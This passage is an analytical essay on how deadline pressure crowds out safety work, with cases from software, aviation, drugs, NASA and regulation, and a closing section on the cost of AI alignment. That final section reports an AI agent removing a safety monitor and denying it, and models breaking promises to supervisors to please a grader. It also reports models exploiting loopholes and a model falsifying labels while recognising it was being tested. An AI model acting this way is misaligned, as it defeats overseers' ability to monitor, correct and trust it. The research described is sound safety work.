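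Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. A month after the board's report, the company expanded the program and put security "above all else", including new features. It also tied part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones, according to Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024). *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* notes that the company did not halt development of its main products this time. By April 2025, however, it had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025).

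Paying leaders for security gives them a reason to accept a delay. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests they will favor whatever the milestones measure. A leader might hurry to finish a countable task, such as shutting down unused applications, and put off redesigning an old system whose weaknesses nobody has measured.

Microsoft's latest progress report, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three of the program's objectives as having reached their targets, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. The previous report, in November 2025, covered 28 objectives, so if the number has not changed, ten fall into none of these groups. Sign-in methods that resist password theft now protect 99.97% of user-device combinations, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). The company has also blocked 83% of its automated software-building systems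 from downloading code from unapproved sources.

These are real precautions, but Microsoft chose what to measure and reported the results itself. The results don't show how many break-ins the program prevented, and an attacker may need only one of the remaining gaps to get in.

### A safer language for Android

Google took a different approach with Android, its operating system for phones. Programmers had written much of Android in C and C++, languages that let a program read or change memory it should not touch. Bugs that allow this are called memory-safety flaws, and attackers can use them to take control of a device. Code with such a flaw may still work in a demonstration, so a programmer in a hurry can easily leave it in.

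Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these flaws through its compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into a working program. The compiler won't build a program unless it can establish that the code uses memory safely, so a team can't postpone this check until after the launch. Programmers can turn off some of the protection in sections marked "unsafe", but these make up only about 4% of Android's Rust code, and reviewers give them extra attention.

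Google uses Rust mainly for new code and has not tried to rewrite all its old code. That makes sense if old code becomes safer as people repair it, as seemed to happen in OpenBSD. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share fell below 20% for the first time that year.

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their smaller share was not simply the result of an increase in other flaws. Rust may not be the only cause, because Google introduced other protections during those years.

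The comparison between languages is more direct. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and had fixed it before release. Its older C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to examine the Rust code. But even if Google found nine more flaws, the rate would be two per million lines, about 500 times lower than in the older code.

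Rust also seems to save time. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google's engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, safety work here makes other work easier, so pressure to deliver no longer discourages it.

Vander Stoep compared only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both Rust and C++, but nobody assigned the languages at random. If teams chose Rust for new, self-contained parts and kept C++ for changes to complicated old ones, Rust would look better than it is. Rust's advantage did not shrink as more people adopted it, though, so a few enthusiastic experts probably don't account for the whole difference.

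Learning a new language also takes time. Vander Stoep suspects that reviews of Rust code became faster between 2023 and 2024 because the team had become more skilled. A small company with C++ programmers and three months until its first launch might therefore lose time by switching to Rust, even if it would save time later. Google could take the time to learn Rust because Android was already a mature product.

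Rust also doesn't prevent many other flaws, such as a missing check on whether a user may open a file. Google's Android updates patched 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and more than 200 in November (Arghire, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Android can't have become eight times less safe in a month, so monthly totals are as unreliable a guide to its safety as they were to that of Windows.

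### The Team Software Process

Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to change how engineers agree to deadlines. In the Team Software Process, which he developed in the late 1990s, the engineers estimate the work themselves. If managers want the product sooner, the team presents alternative plans, such as dropping features or adding people. This makes it normal to report an impossible deadline before work begins, when doing so hurts an engineer much less than admitting it late does in Austin's model.

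Engineers also record their hours and every defect they find, and they review their own code before anyone tests it. Finding defects early leaves less work for the end of the project, where Brooks saw schedules go wrong. In *The Team Software Process (TSP) in Practice* (2003), Noopur Davis and Julia Mullaney reported results from about 20 projects at 13 organizations. On average, system testing took less than a fifth of the schedule and projects finished 6% late. The delivered code averaged 0.06 defects per thousand lines, while organizations with the most highly rated development processes typically delivered about one per thousand.

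The organizations in these results chose to adopt the process, and a company that will pay for weeks of training and ask its engineers to record their hours is probably better managed than most. If such companies would have delivered 0.5 defects per thousand lines without the process, then it reduced their defects by a factor of eight, not the factor of 17 found by comparing them with other organizations. Teams that gave up on the process are also less likely to have sent in data. The institute that published the results had created and taught the process.

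A fairer test would train randomly chosen teams within one company and compare them with teams still waiting for training. It would also need to count dangerous defects separately, because a misspelled menu and a faulty brake command count equally in the published figure.

### Google's error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), written by Google engineers, describes how the company uses error budgets to balance releasing changes against keeping a service reliable. Developers want to release often, while the engineers who run a service want fewer changes, because changes cause about 70% of outages. With an error budget, the two groups agree in advance on how much failure is acceptable, so they don't have to argue over each release.

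If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it may fail for 0.1% of the time. A 30-day month has 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so the budget is

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

Suppose a service fails for 30 minutes on the 6th, leaving 13.2 minutes in its failure budget. The team then skips a test to release a new version perhaps a day sooner. On the 15th, that release causes another 20 minutes of failure, which puts the team 6.8 minutes over budget. It must now stop releasing new features and work on reliability. If Google counts failures over the previous 30 days, the first outage drops out of the total on the 6th of the next month, and the team can resume releases after a three-week halt.

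| Target | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |

A developer under pressure therefore has a selfish reason to test. A team that has used only five minutes of its budget by the end of the month can also risk a less certain release. Managers can still weaken the rule by making exceptions. A sample policy that Google published in 2018 allows security fixes and the most urgent repairs to continue during a freeze, and refers disputes to the chief technology officer.

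The evidence that error budgets work comes mostly from the experience of people who use them. Google has not published a comparison of similar services with and without them. A company that can measure its failures precisely enough to use error budgets is also likely to have good engineers and good tests already.

Error budgets are also a poor fit for rare disasters and for harm that doesn't interrupt the service. The hackers who stole Microsoft's key read email while the service kept working, so they would not have used up any of an error budget. A budget that counted only outages might even have encouraged Microsoft to stop replacing its keys, which it did after an outage. For safety work, the budget would have to count something closer to the harm, such as overdue key replacements. An error budget also starts only when people begin using the service, so it can't stop an unsafe first version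 from launching.

### Which changes lasted

Microsoft kept its development process after the executives who ordered it stepped down, but security became a lower priority. Gates gave up his daily role in 2008. In 2014, a few months after Satya Nadella became chief executive, Microsoft closed its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved much of its work to other divisions. Teams continued to use the process, but by the time of the 2023 break-in, Microsoft was competing mainly in cloud services, where much of the danger came from how it ran its systems.

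In February 2026, Nadella replaced Charlie Bell, the security chief who had led Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, with Hayete Gallot. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, argues that the company put security first only while the government was pressing it to, and that the pressure ended after the Trump administration disbanded the review board. Uren also points out that Nadella's announcement focused on selling security products and hardly mentioned making Microsoft's own products secure. In July, Gallot replaced several senior executives and moved towards AI security products, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft's New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026).

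Microsoft was still publishing targets and results five months after Bell was replaced, and in September its leaders told Geller (2026), for *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that the changes were working. The program has therefore survived so far, though an announcement is weak evidence of what engineers do every day. A better test will come when a security objective threatens to delay an important AI product.

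The Team Software Process never became common. Humphrey died in 2010, and many companies adopted agile methods, which rely on short cycles of work and usually require much less record-keeping. Error budgets spread well beyond Google, and several companies now sell software to track them. But outsiders can't easily tell how often managers enforce a freeze when it would delay an important launch.

Android's change has the best record. Google put a new executive in charge of Android in April 2024, and in the first nine months of 2025 Android's developers added slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted code. If Rust continues to save time, even an executive who cared only about speed would have no reason to return to C++ for new code, so the safeguard does not depend on a manager who is willing to miss a deadline.

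## Laws, liability and independent authorities

Android's developers had a selfish reason to keep using Rust: it saved them time. Most safety work doesn't benefit developers so directly, and a company in a hurry may do it only if outsiders penalize skipping it. The table ranks five ways to do this by the strength of the evidence that they increase safety work.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | When it takes effect |
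|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deadlines for publishing flaws | Repair times for thousands of flaws | After release |
| 2 | Permission before sale | Decades of drug approvals | Before release |
| 3 | Liability for harm | A change in the law on small aircraft, with mixed results | After harm, though companies can plan for it |
| 4 | A safety authority outside the schedule | A few decisions at NASA | Before release |
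| 5 | Minimum security duties | No measured effect on safety yet | Mostly before release |

The measure with the best evidence does the least to make first versions safer, because it applies only after someone finds a flaw in a product already on sale.

### Deadlines for publishing flaws

A researcher who finds a security flaw often reports it to the company privately and sets a date for publishing the details. Publication embarrasses the company and helps attackers, so the company has a reason to release a patch first. This kind of deadline produces safety work because it applies to the repair itself.

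In a 2008 model by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, a software company left to itself patches flaws later than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the loss from attacks. An outsider can correct this by threatening to publish the flaw. Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, later found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

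That result concerns publication itself, but the study of shared flaws by Arora and colleagues offers some indirect evidence about the threat of publication. They found that patching times also depended on companies in other markets whose products had the same flaw. Those companies weren't competing for the same customers, but any of them could reveal the flaw by patching it first.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data that Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang made available. In the raw figures, public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, perhaps because researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and companies hurried to fix those. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post concludes that patches for private flaws took 35% longer. But in the type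 of model it uses, a positive coefficient means patches arrive sooner. The average effect it calculates for private flaws is positive, so its results contradict its conclusion unless it describes its variable the wrong way round.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix the flaws it finds. Its researchers had previously let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025, companies had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the 90-day limit or a 14-day extension (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). One company responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years.

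Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, reported average repair times for different companies and projects.

| | 2019: days to fix (flaws) | 2021: days to fix (flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 (61) | 64 (11) |
| Microsoft | 85 (46) | 76 (16) |
| Google | 49 (26) | 53 (17) |
| Linux | 32 (12) | 15 (5) |
| Others | 63 (54) | 29 (14) |
| All | 67 (199) | 52 (63) |

Much of the improvement came from the "others", which may not have been the same companies in both years. If we leave them out and keep the 2019 mix of the remaining four, the average falls only from 68 days to 62.

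Deadlines can also take time from other safety work. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have fixed the flaws it reported before those that other people reported without a deadline. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, since the deadline penalizes delay only on the flaws Project Zero reported. Hurried patches may also be faulty. Project Zero says companies' first patches have several times been incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

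Researchers are now shortening their deadlines because AI models make it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw. Project Zero's limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026). The team is making the change in stages partly because companies warned that they might stop trying if it set a deadline they couldn't meet.

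Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets limits of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with those it reports in January 2027. The company admits that this may put more pressure on software maintainers and says it will supply patches where it can. It also admits that it did not publish some serious flaws when its existing 90-day limit expired, and instead gave their maintainers 30 more days. Such extensions can prevent harm, but companies that come to expect them have less reason to meet the deadline.

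### Permission before sale

An American drug company that is behind schedule can't save time by skipping trials, because it can't legally sell a new drug without FDA approval. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey withheld approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate, although the drug's American distributor repeatedly pressed her to hurry. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

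Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were both safe and effective. The FDA then reviewed drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 without proof that they worked. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many companies had evidently not done convincing trials when no law required them. This is strong evidence that requiring approval leads companies to test their products, though it concerns effectiveness more than safety.

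The drawback is delay and fewer new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that the law had done patients more harm than good. But the number of new drugs also fell in other countries, so the law may have caused only part of the decline.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law on fees and deadlines had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years had been lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Patients may therefore have gained overall, even if review deadlines made some drugs less safe, as Carpenter argued.

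Aircraft makers also need permission, but they do much of the checking themselves. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of a new design, so it delegates work to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. Delegation saves time, but the people deciding whether the safety work is good enough then work for a company that may be behind schedule.

FAA managers told unions representing the agency's staff that one reason for delegating more was industry concern about the FAA's place on the "critical path", the chain of tasks that determines how soon a project can finish. In *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2017), the unions argued that taking FAA engineers off that path could make aircraft less safe.

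Congress nevertheless pushed for more delegation in October 2018, a few weeks before the first 737 MAX crash. The law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a manufacturer's approved manual, with limited exceptions, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal statutes. The law can't have caused the crashes, because the FAA had certified the plane the year before.

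In December 2020 Congress repealed that instruction and made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who do the FAA's work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Congress also required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. For some projects, the FAA must now convene a board of technical specialists from outside the project to look for features whose failure could be catastrophic, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*.

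Nobody has measured whether this made aircraft safer, and accident counts are unlikely to show whether it did anytime soon. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, so even a large improvement would be hard to detect. An expert panel created by the 2020 law reported in 2024 that a reorganization had made it harder for managers to interfere with members of Boeing's delegated unit, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay.

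Parts of the reform have also moved slowly. *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, the FAA's proposed rule on what safety-critical information manufacturers must disclose, did not appear until 2024. The law set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Two new versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss it, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

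The FAA certified one of those versions, the MAX 10, in October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Stricter certification explains only part of that time, because Boeing also had to redesign an engine anti-icing system that could overheat.

A committee that reviewed certification for the US Department of Transportation (2020) after the crashes described American aviation as extremely safe and warned that too much regulation stifles innovation. Regulators can also keep companies waiting without any benefit to safety. For example, Congress told the FAA to update its standards for electric aircraft engines by May 2027, but the advisory committee that was supposed to do the work lost its members in August 2025, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service.

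The FAA has meanwhile begun to delegate more again. In July 2026, after an eight-month review of Boeing's production and quality systems, it restored the company's authority to declare individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft fit to fly (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). This authority is narrower than the power to approve a new design.

### Liability for harm

Liability makes a company pay for more of the damage it causes. In the earlier release example, a company that bore 30% of the expected loss shipped early. If a new law raised its share to 60%, waiting a month would save it $12 million and cost it $10 million, so it would wait.

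The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is an attempt to do this for software. Makers must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the makers were not at fault, and the law blog Inside Privacy expects more claims because the directive now covers software and AI. The directive is too new to judge because it applies only to products that go on sale after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, so no court has yet ruled on one. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, but only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

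The directive also leaves large gaps. It covers injury, damage to personal property and the destruction of personal data, but not the theft of data as such, and businesses can't claim under it. If hackers used insecure cameras to knock a company like Dyn offline, the directive would not make the camera maker pay for the company's losses.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue. This shows that liability can make the people it compensates less careful, but it doesn't show how liability affects the design of new aircraft. The effect may also be weaker for software, because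 users can do little about a flaw they can't see.

Manufacturers blamed liability for the fall in small-aircraft production from almost 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna started making piston-engine planes again after the law changed. Fuel prices, recessions and a large supply of used planes also hurt sales, so liability was probably not the only cause.

### A safety authority outside the schedule

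The board that investigated the loss of Columbia recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to set engineering requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so that it could refuse a launch without suffering for the delay. Before Challenger, by contrast, the manager who waived the launch constraint on the boosters was also responsible for getting them ready to fly.

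NASA set up the authority by early 2005 but soon moved much of it to senior engineers at its field centers, who knew the projects better but were closer to the managers they might have to oppose. In a 2005 study, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated how the authority might develop. In some runs it sustained itself, while in others it lost influence and collapsed.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because he thought a delay would put later flights under more schedule pressure. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could take shelter on the space station if the Shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

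Their objection reached the top of the agency, unlike the engineers' objections to launching Challenger. But the authority did not prevent the launch, and one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right.

Seven members of the group that assessed NASA's return to flight thought the agency's habits had changed too little. They wrote in 2005 that managers had kept setting launch dates a few months away, which discouraged repairs that would have taken longer. Investigators made a similar criticism of Starliner two decades later. NASA's technical authorities supported bringing Starliner back empty in 2024, but they had not stopped it from launching with a crew, even though some of its thrusters had failed on an earlier test flight. With so few decisions to study, we can't estimate how often an independent authority prevents accidents.

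### Minimum security duties

Since April 29, 2024, companies selling most Internet-connected consumer devices in Britain have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a way to report flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives a camera maker a reason to use unique passwords, even if giving every device the same one would save it $250,000.

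The duties are deliberately modest. A company must state how long it will provide updates, but the law sets no minimum. Companies declare their own compliance, and no official checks a product before it goes on sale. Surveys by the security company Copper Horse have found that a growing share of device makers publish a way to report flaws. That share was already rising before the law took effect, and nobody has shown that British devices have become harder to attack.

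From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected hardware and software to assess security risks during design, ship products without known exploitable flaws and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Most makers can check their own compliance, but some higher-risk products need an outside assessment.

The duty to report problems began on September 11, 2026, as planned, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC. A company must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in its product. Before then, companies had mainly shared such information voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues point out in *Get Ready* (2026).

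The reporting duty is too recent for its effect to be measured, and the main duties have not begun. In 2022 the European Commission, which proposed the law, forecast that it would cost up to €29 billion and reduce losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year.

A similar rule for cars suggests that some products will disappear. Porsche stopped selling its gasoline Macan in the EU in 2024 rather than redesign an aging model to meet new cybersecurity requirements. Customers lost a choice, but the rule also stopped sales of new cars that didn't meet the standard, as intended.

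Dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour reporting rule in an open letter in 2023. They argued that it would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The EU kept the rule but allowed officials to delay passing on sensitive reports in exceptional cases.

The website for these reports had to be ready by the same legal date. It was not yet running on June 29, 2026, according to *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), an article from an independent guide to the law. The European Commission said in an update before the launch that functional and security testing were still under way.

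## Whether costly value specification leads to neglected alignment

A law can require a camera maker to set unique passwords because engineers know how to do it, but nobody yet knows how to reliably make a very capable AI system pursue what its developers intend. Some researchers expect companies to build such systems before anyone learns how.

### The 50% estimate

In 2017 Yudkowsky put a figure on the extra time alignment would take. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. He argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes T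 months, then

minimum delay = the smaller of T/2 and 24 months.

| Careless project | Minimum delay | Careful project | Delay as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 18 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 50% |
| 48 months | 24 months | 72 months | 50% |
| 60 months | 24 months | 84 months | 40% |
| 120 months | 24 months | 144 months | 20% |

These delays are minimums, and even with them the careful project may have little more than a one-in-four chance of success. A 90% chance would presumably require a longer delay.

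Yudkowsky argued that no project manager would promise a highly reliable feature that affects every part of a program for only 10% more time. He was answering people who agreed that a capable system could have any goal but doubted that giving it good ones would take much more time, and he thought they were making an ordinary planning mistake. If he is right, developers will also underestimate how long alignment takes. Kuutila and colleagues found that wrong estimates are the usual source of time pressure, so a careful project could run late even without a rival.

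### Where the time goes

Working out what the system should value causes only part of the delay. A careless team can skip that step and train its system to obey orders or earn rewards. A careful team must also build tools that show what the system is thinking, perhaps including a separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the main one. The careful team tests for longer, and people have to approve design changes and the system's most important actions. The team also rejects some fast designs, such as a huge neural network for a job where somebody needs to follow the reasoning.

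The argument therefore doesn't depend on values being hard to write down. Suppose a careful project is delayed by 12 months, three for writing down values and nine for everything else. If writing down values took no time, the project would still finish nine months late.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a 2017 list by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, describes how such delays might arise. In one example, a team wants an alarm that goes off when its system has a certain kind of thought. But the team can't interpret the system's thoughts, or the thoughts are scattered across many parts, so the team spends months rebuilding the system before it can install the alarm. Soares warned that the items were just the first that came to mind.

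Yudkowsky supported the 50% figure mostly by analogy. NASA wrote almost bug-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, and he thought OpenBSD's strict code approval had probably added far more than 50% to the time each feature took. He also suggested that surgeons would work much faster if they were allowed to kill a tenth of their patients. He gave no measurements of how much longer any of this work took.

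The analogies make it plausible that high reliability is expensive, but they don't show that deadlines remove it, since in most of them somebody paid for it. OpenBSD's developers put security first and still kept to a regular release schedule. NASA, however, paid for careful software but postponed its foam investigation. Higher costs also don't necessarily mean delay, since some of the extra money may pay for reviewers who work at the same time as the programmers. Customers who pay for a rocket launch also notice immediately if the rocket explodes.

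### From a longer project to a neglected one

Concluding that developers will neglect alignment requires three further premises. One is that rivals are close behind. The introduction to Soares's list says a careful group needs a lead of more than a year, and predicts that less careful groups will otherwise "race ahead and destroy the world". Under Yudkowsky's rule, a 12-month lead covers the minimum delay only if the careless project would take 24 months or less. If it would take 60 months, the careful group finishes a year too late.

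However, a developer can do only part of this work. If alignment takes 12 extra months and the nearest rival is three months behind, the developer can do a quarter of the extra work without losing its lead. Whether that is dangerous depends on what that part of the work achieves. Customers or a regulator may also demand the same precautions from the rival, in which case neither company falls behind by taking them.

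Another premise is that buyers can't tell an aligned system from an unaligned one, since they would otherwise demand alignment. The last premise is that much of the harm falls on others. This is plausible when an AI agent deletes a stranger's files, but a disaster that killed everyone would also kill the developers. They might still take the risk if they underestimated it or, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, if they thought a rival's victory would be nearly as bad.

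Yudkowsky was also writing about a system that has to work the first time, in conditions nobody can fully test beforehand. Companies now release models in series and correct many faults between releases. His argument applies less to those faults than to a failure nobody could repair.

### Stating values has become cheap

In 2017 it was reasonable to think that programmers would have to explain human values to a machine almost from nothing. Yudkowsky argued that a system that could recognize ordinary facts would not automatically recognize concepts that involve values, or act on them. Large language models have since learned a great deal about what people consider kind, fair or rude by training on human writing. That answers much of the worry about recognition, but a model can predict what people would want without acting on it.

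Training a model to do what people want was also good business. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained on human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained the model to produce answers like those they ranked highly. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

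The extra computing for the largest version was small. OpenAI reported 4.9 units for the sample answers and 60 for the rankings, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training, so the share was

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%.

This leaves out the contractors' wages and the researchers' time. The training also lowered scores on some standard language tests, which the researchers called an alignment tax. They greatly reduced the drop by mixing in some of the original training. InstructGPT is good evidence that buyers reward the part of alignment they can see, but weaker evidence about the rest, because the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful.

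Companies can also write their values down in ordinary language. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles. In May 2023 Anthropic published the list it used for its Claude models, which drew on sources including the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*.

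OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company reorganized it in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. For example, a model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

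Writing such a document is much cheaper than training a model, but it doesn't settle every question about values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the five values often conflict. He argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Discussing a separate experiment in training good behavior, OpenAI has also said that deciding which values AI should have requires wider public discussion.

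### Instilling values

Value specification includes stating values and instilling them, and the gap in cost between the two has grown. Instilling values means training the system to actually pursue the stated goals, and verifying them means confirming that the training worked.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The previous Spec already told models not to lie, so a missing rule does not explain the denial.

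Instilling values is hard partly because training rewards what a grader measures. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward, and when the two coincide, it behaves the same either way.

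Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave both copies coding tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

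| Version of o3 | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore almost five times as sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. It was also the more honest version when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty. A company that tested both versions only under that condition would have picked the late one as better aligned, even though it broke far more promises under the other condition.

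On 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also became more likely on average to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' sensitivity changed comparatively little. But the trend varied between tasks, and a finished product would normally have had safety training.

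The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, using versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This may be because Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. That explanation would fit the small difference in o3's early version, but nobody has tested it.

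Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during training. The framework predicts that more varied training, using the same total amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

To see why in a simplified case, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 practice attempts. If all of them involve one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 1,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over ten tasks, the trick can earn reward only 100 times, while working out what the grader wants can still earn it 1,000 times. *Physics of RL*, an earlier piece based on a toy model, similarly hypothesizes that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even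 if it is very rare at the start.

Developers want varied training because it makes models more broadly useful, so the fastest way to a capable model may also make its values harder to instill. But doing what the developer intends is a general strategy, just as reward-seeking is, and it should compete well if graders reward the right things and badly if they can be fooled. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, describes training models in four games with deliberate loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit. Better graders would reduce this problem, but finding their faults takes time.

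### Verifying values

The o3 results also show why a good test score is not enough. If a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behavior, it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Training it against each fault that testers find could only teach it what they look for. Soares anticipated this in his list, warning that a team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually stop seeing warning signs without having made the system safe.

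Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in a test. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, the testers concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because of this awareness and because they had only three days.

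Excluding the runs in which Astra mentioned being tested wouldn't raise the measured rate of misbehavior much. If Astra mentioned a test in half of the label runs and all the falsification happened in the other half, the rate in that other half would still be only 0.34%. The testers' doubt therefore makes most sense if Astra can also recognize a test without mentioning it. Ruling that out would take tests that a model can't distinguish from real work, or tools that reveal what it is computing, much like the transparency tools on Yudkowsky's list.

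### What alignment costs now

No one seems to have systematically estimated how much time and money alignment adds to building any current leading model, or how it changes the model's abilities. To measure this, a company would have to build the same model with and without its safety work and compare the two. Few companies would pay to build the unsafe version. Much of the work also improves the product, as it did for InstructGPT, so it is unclear which hours to count as safety work.

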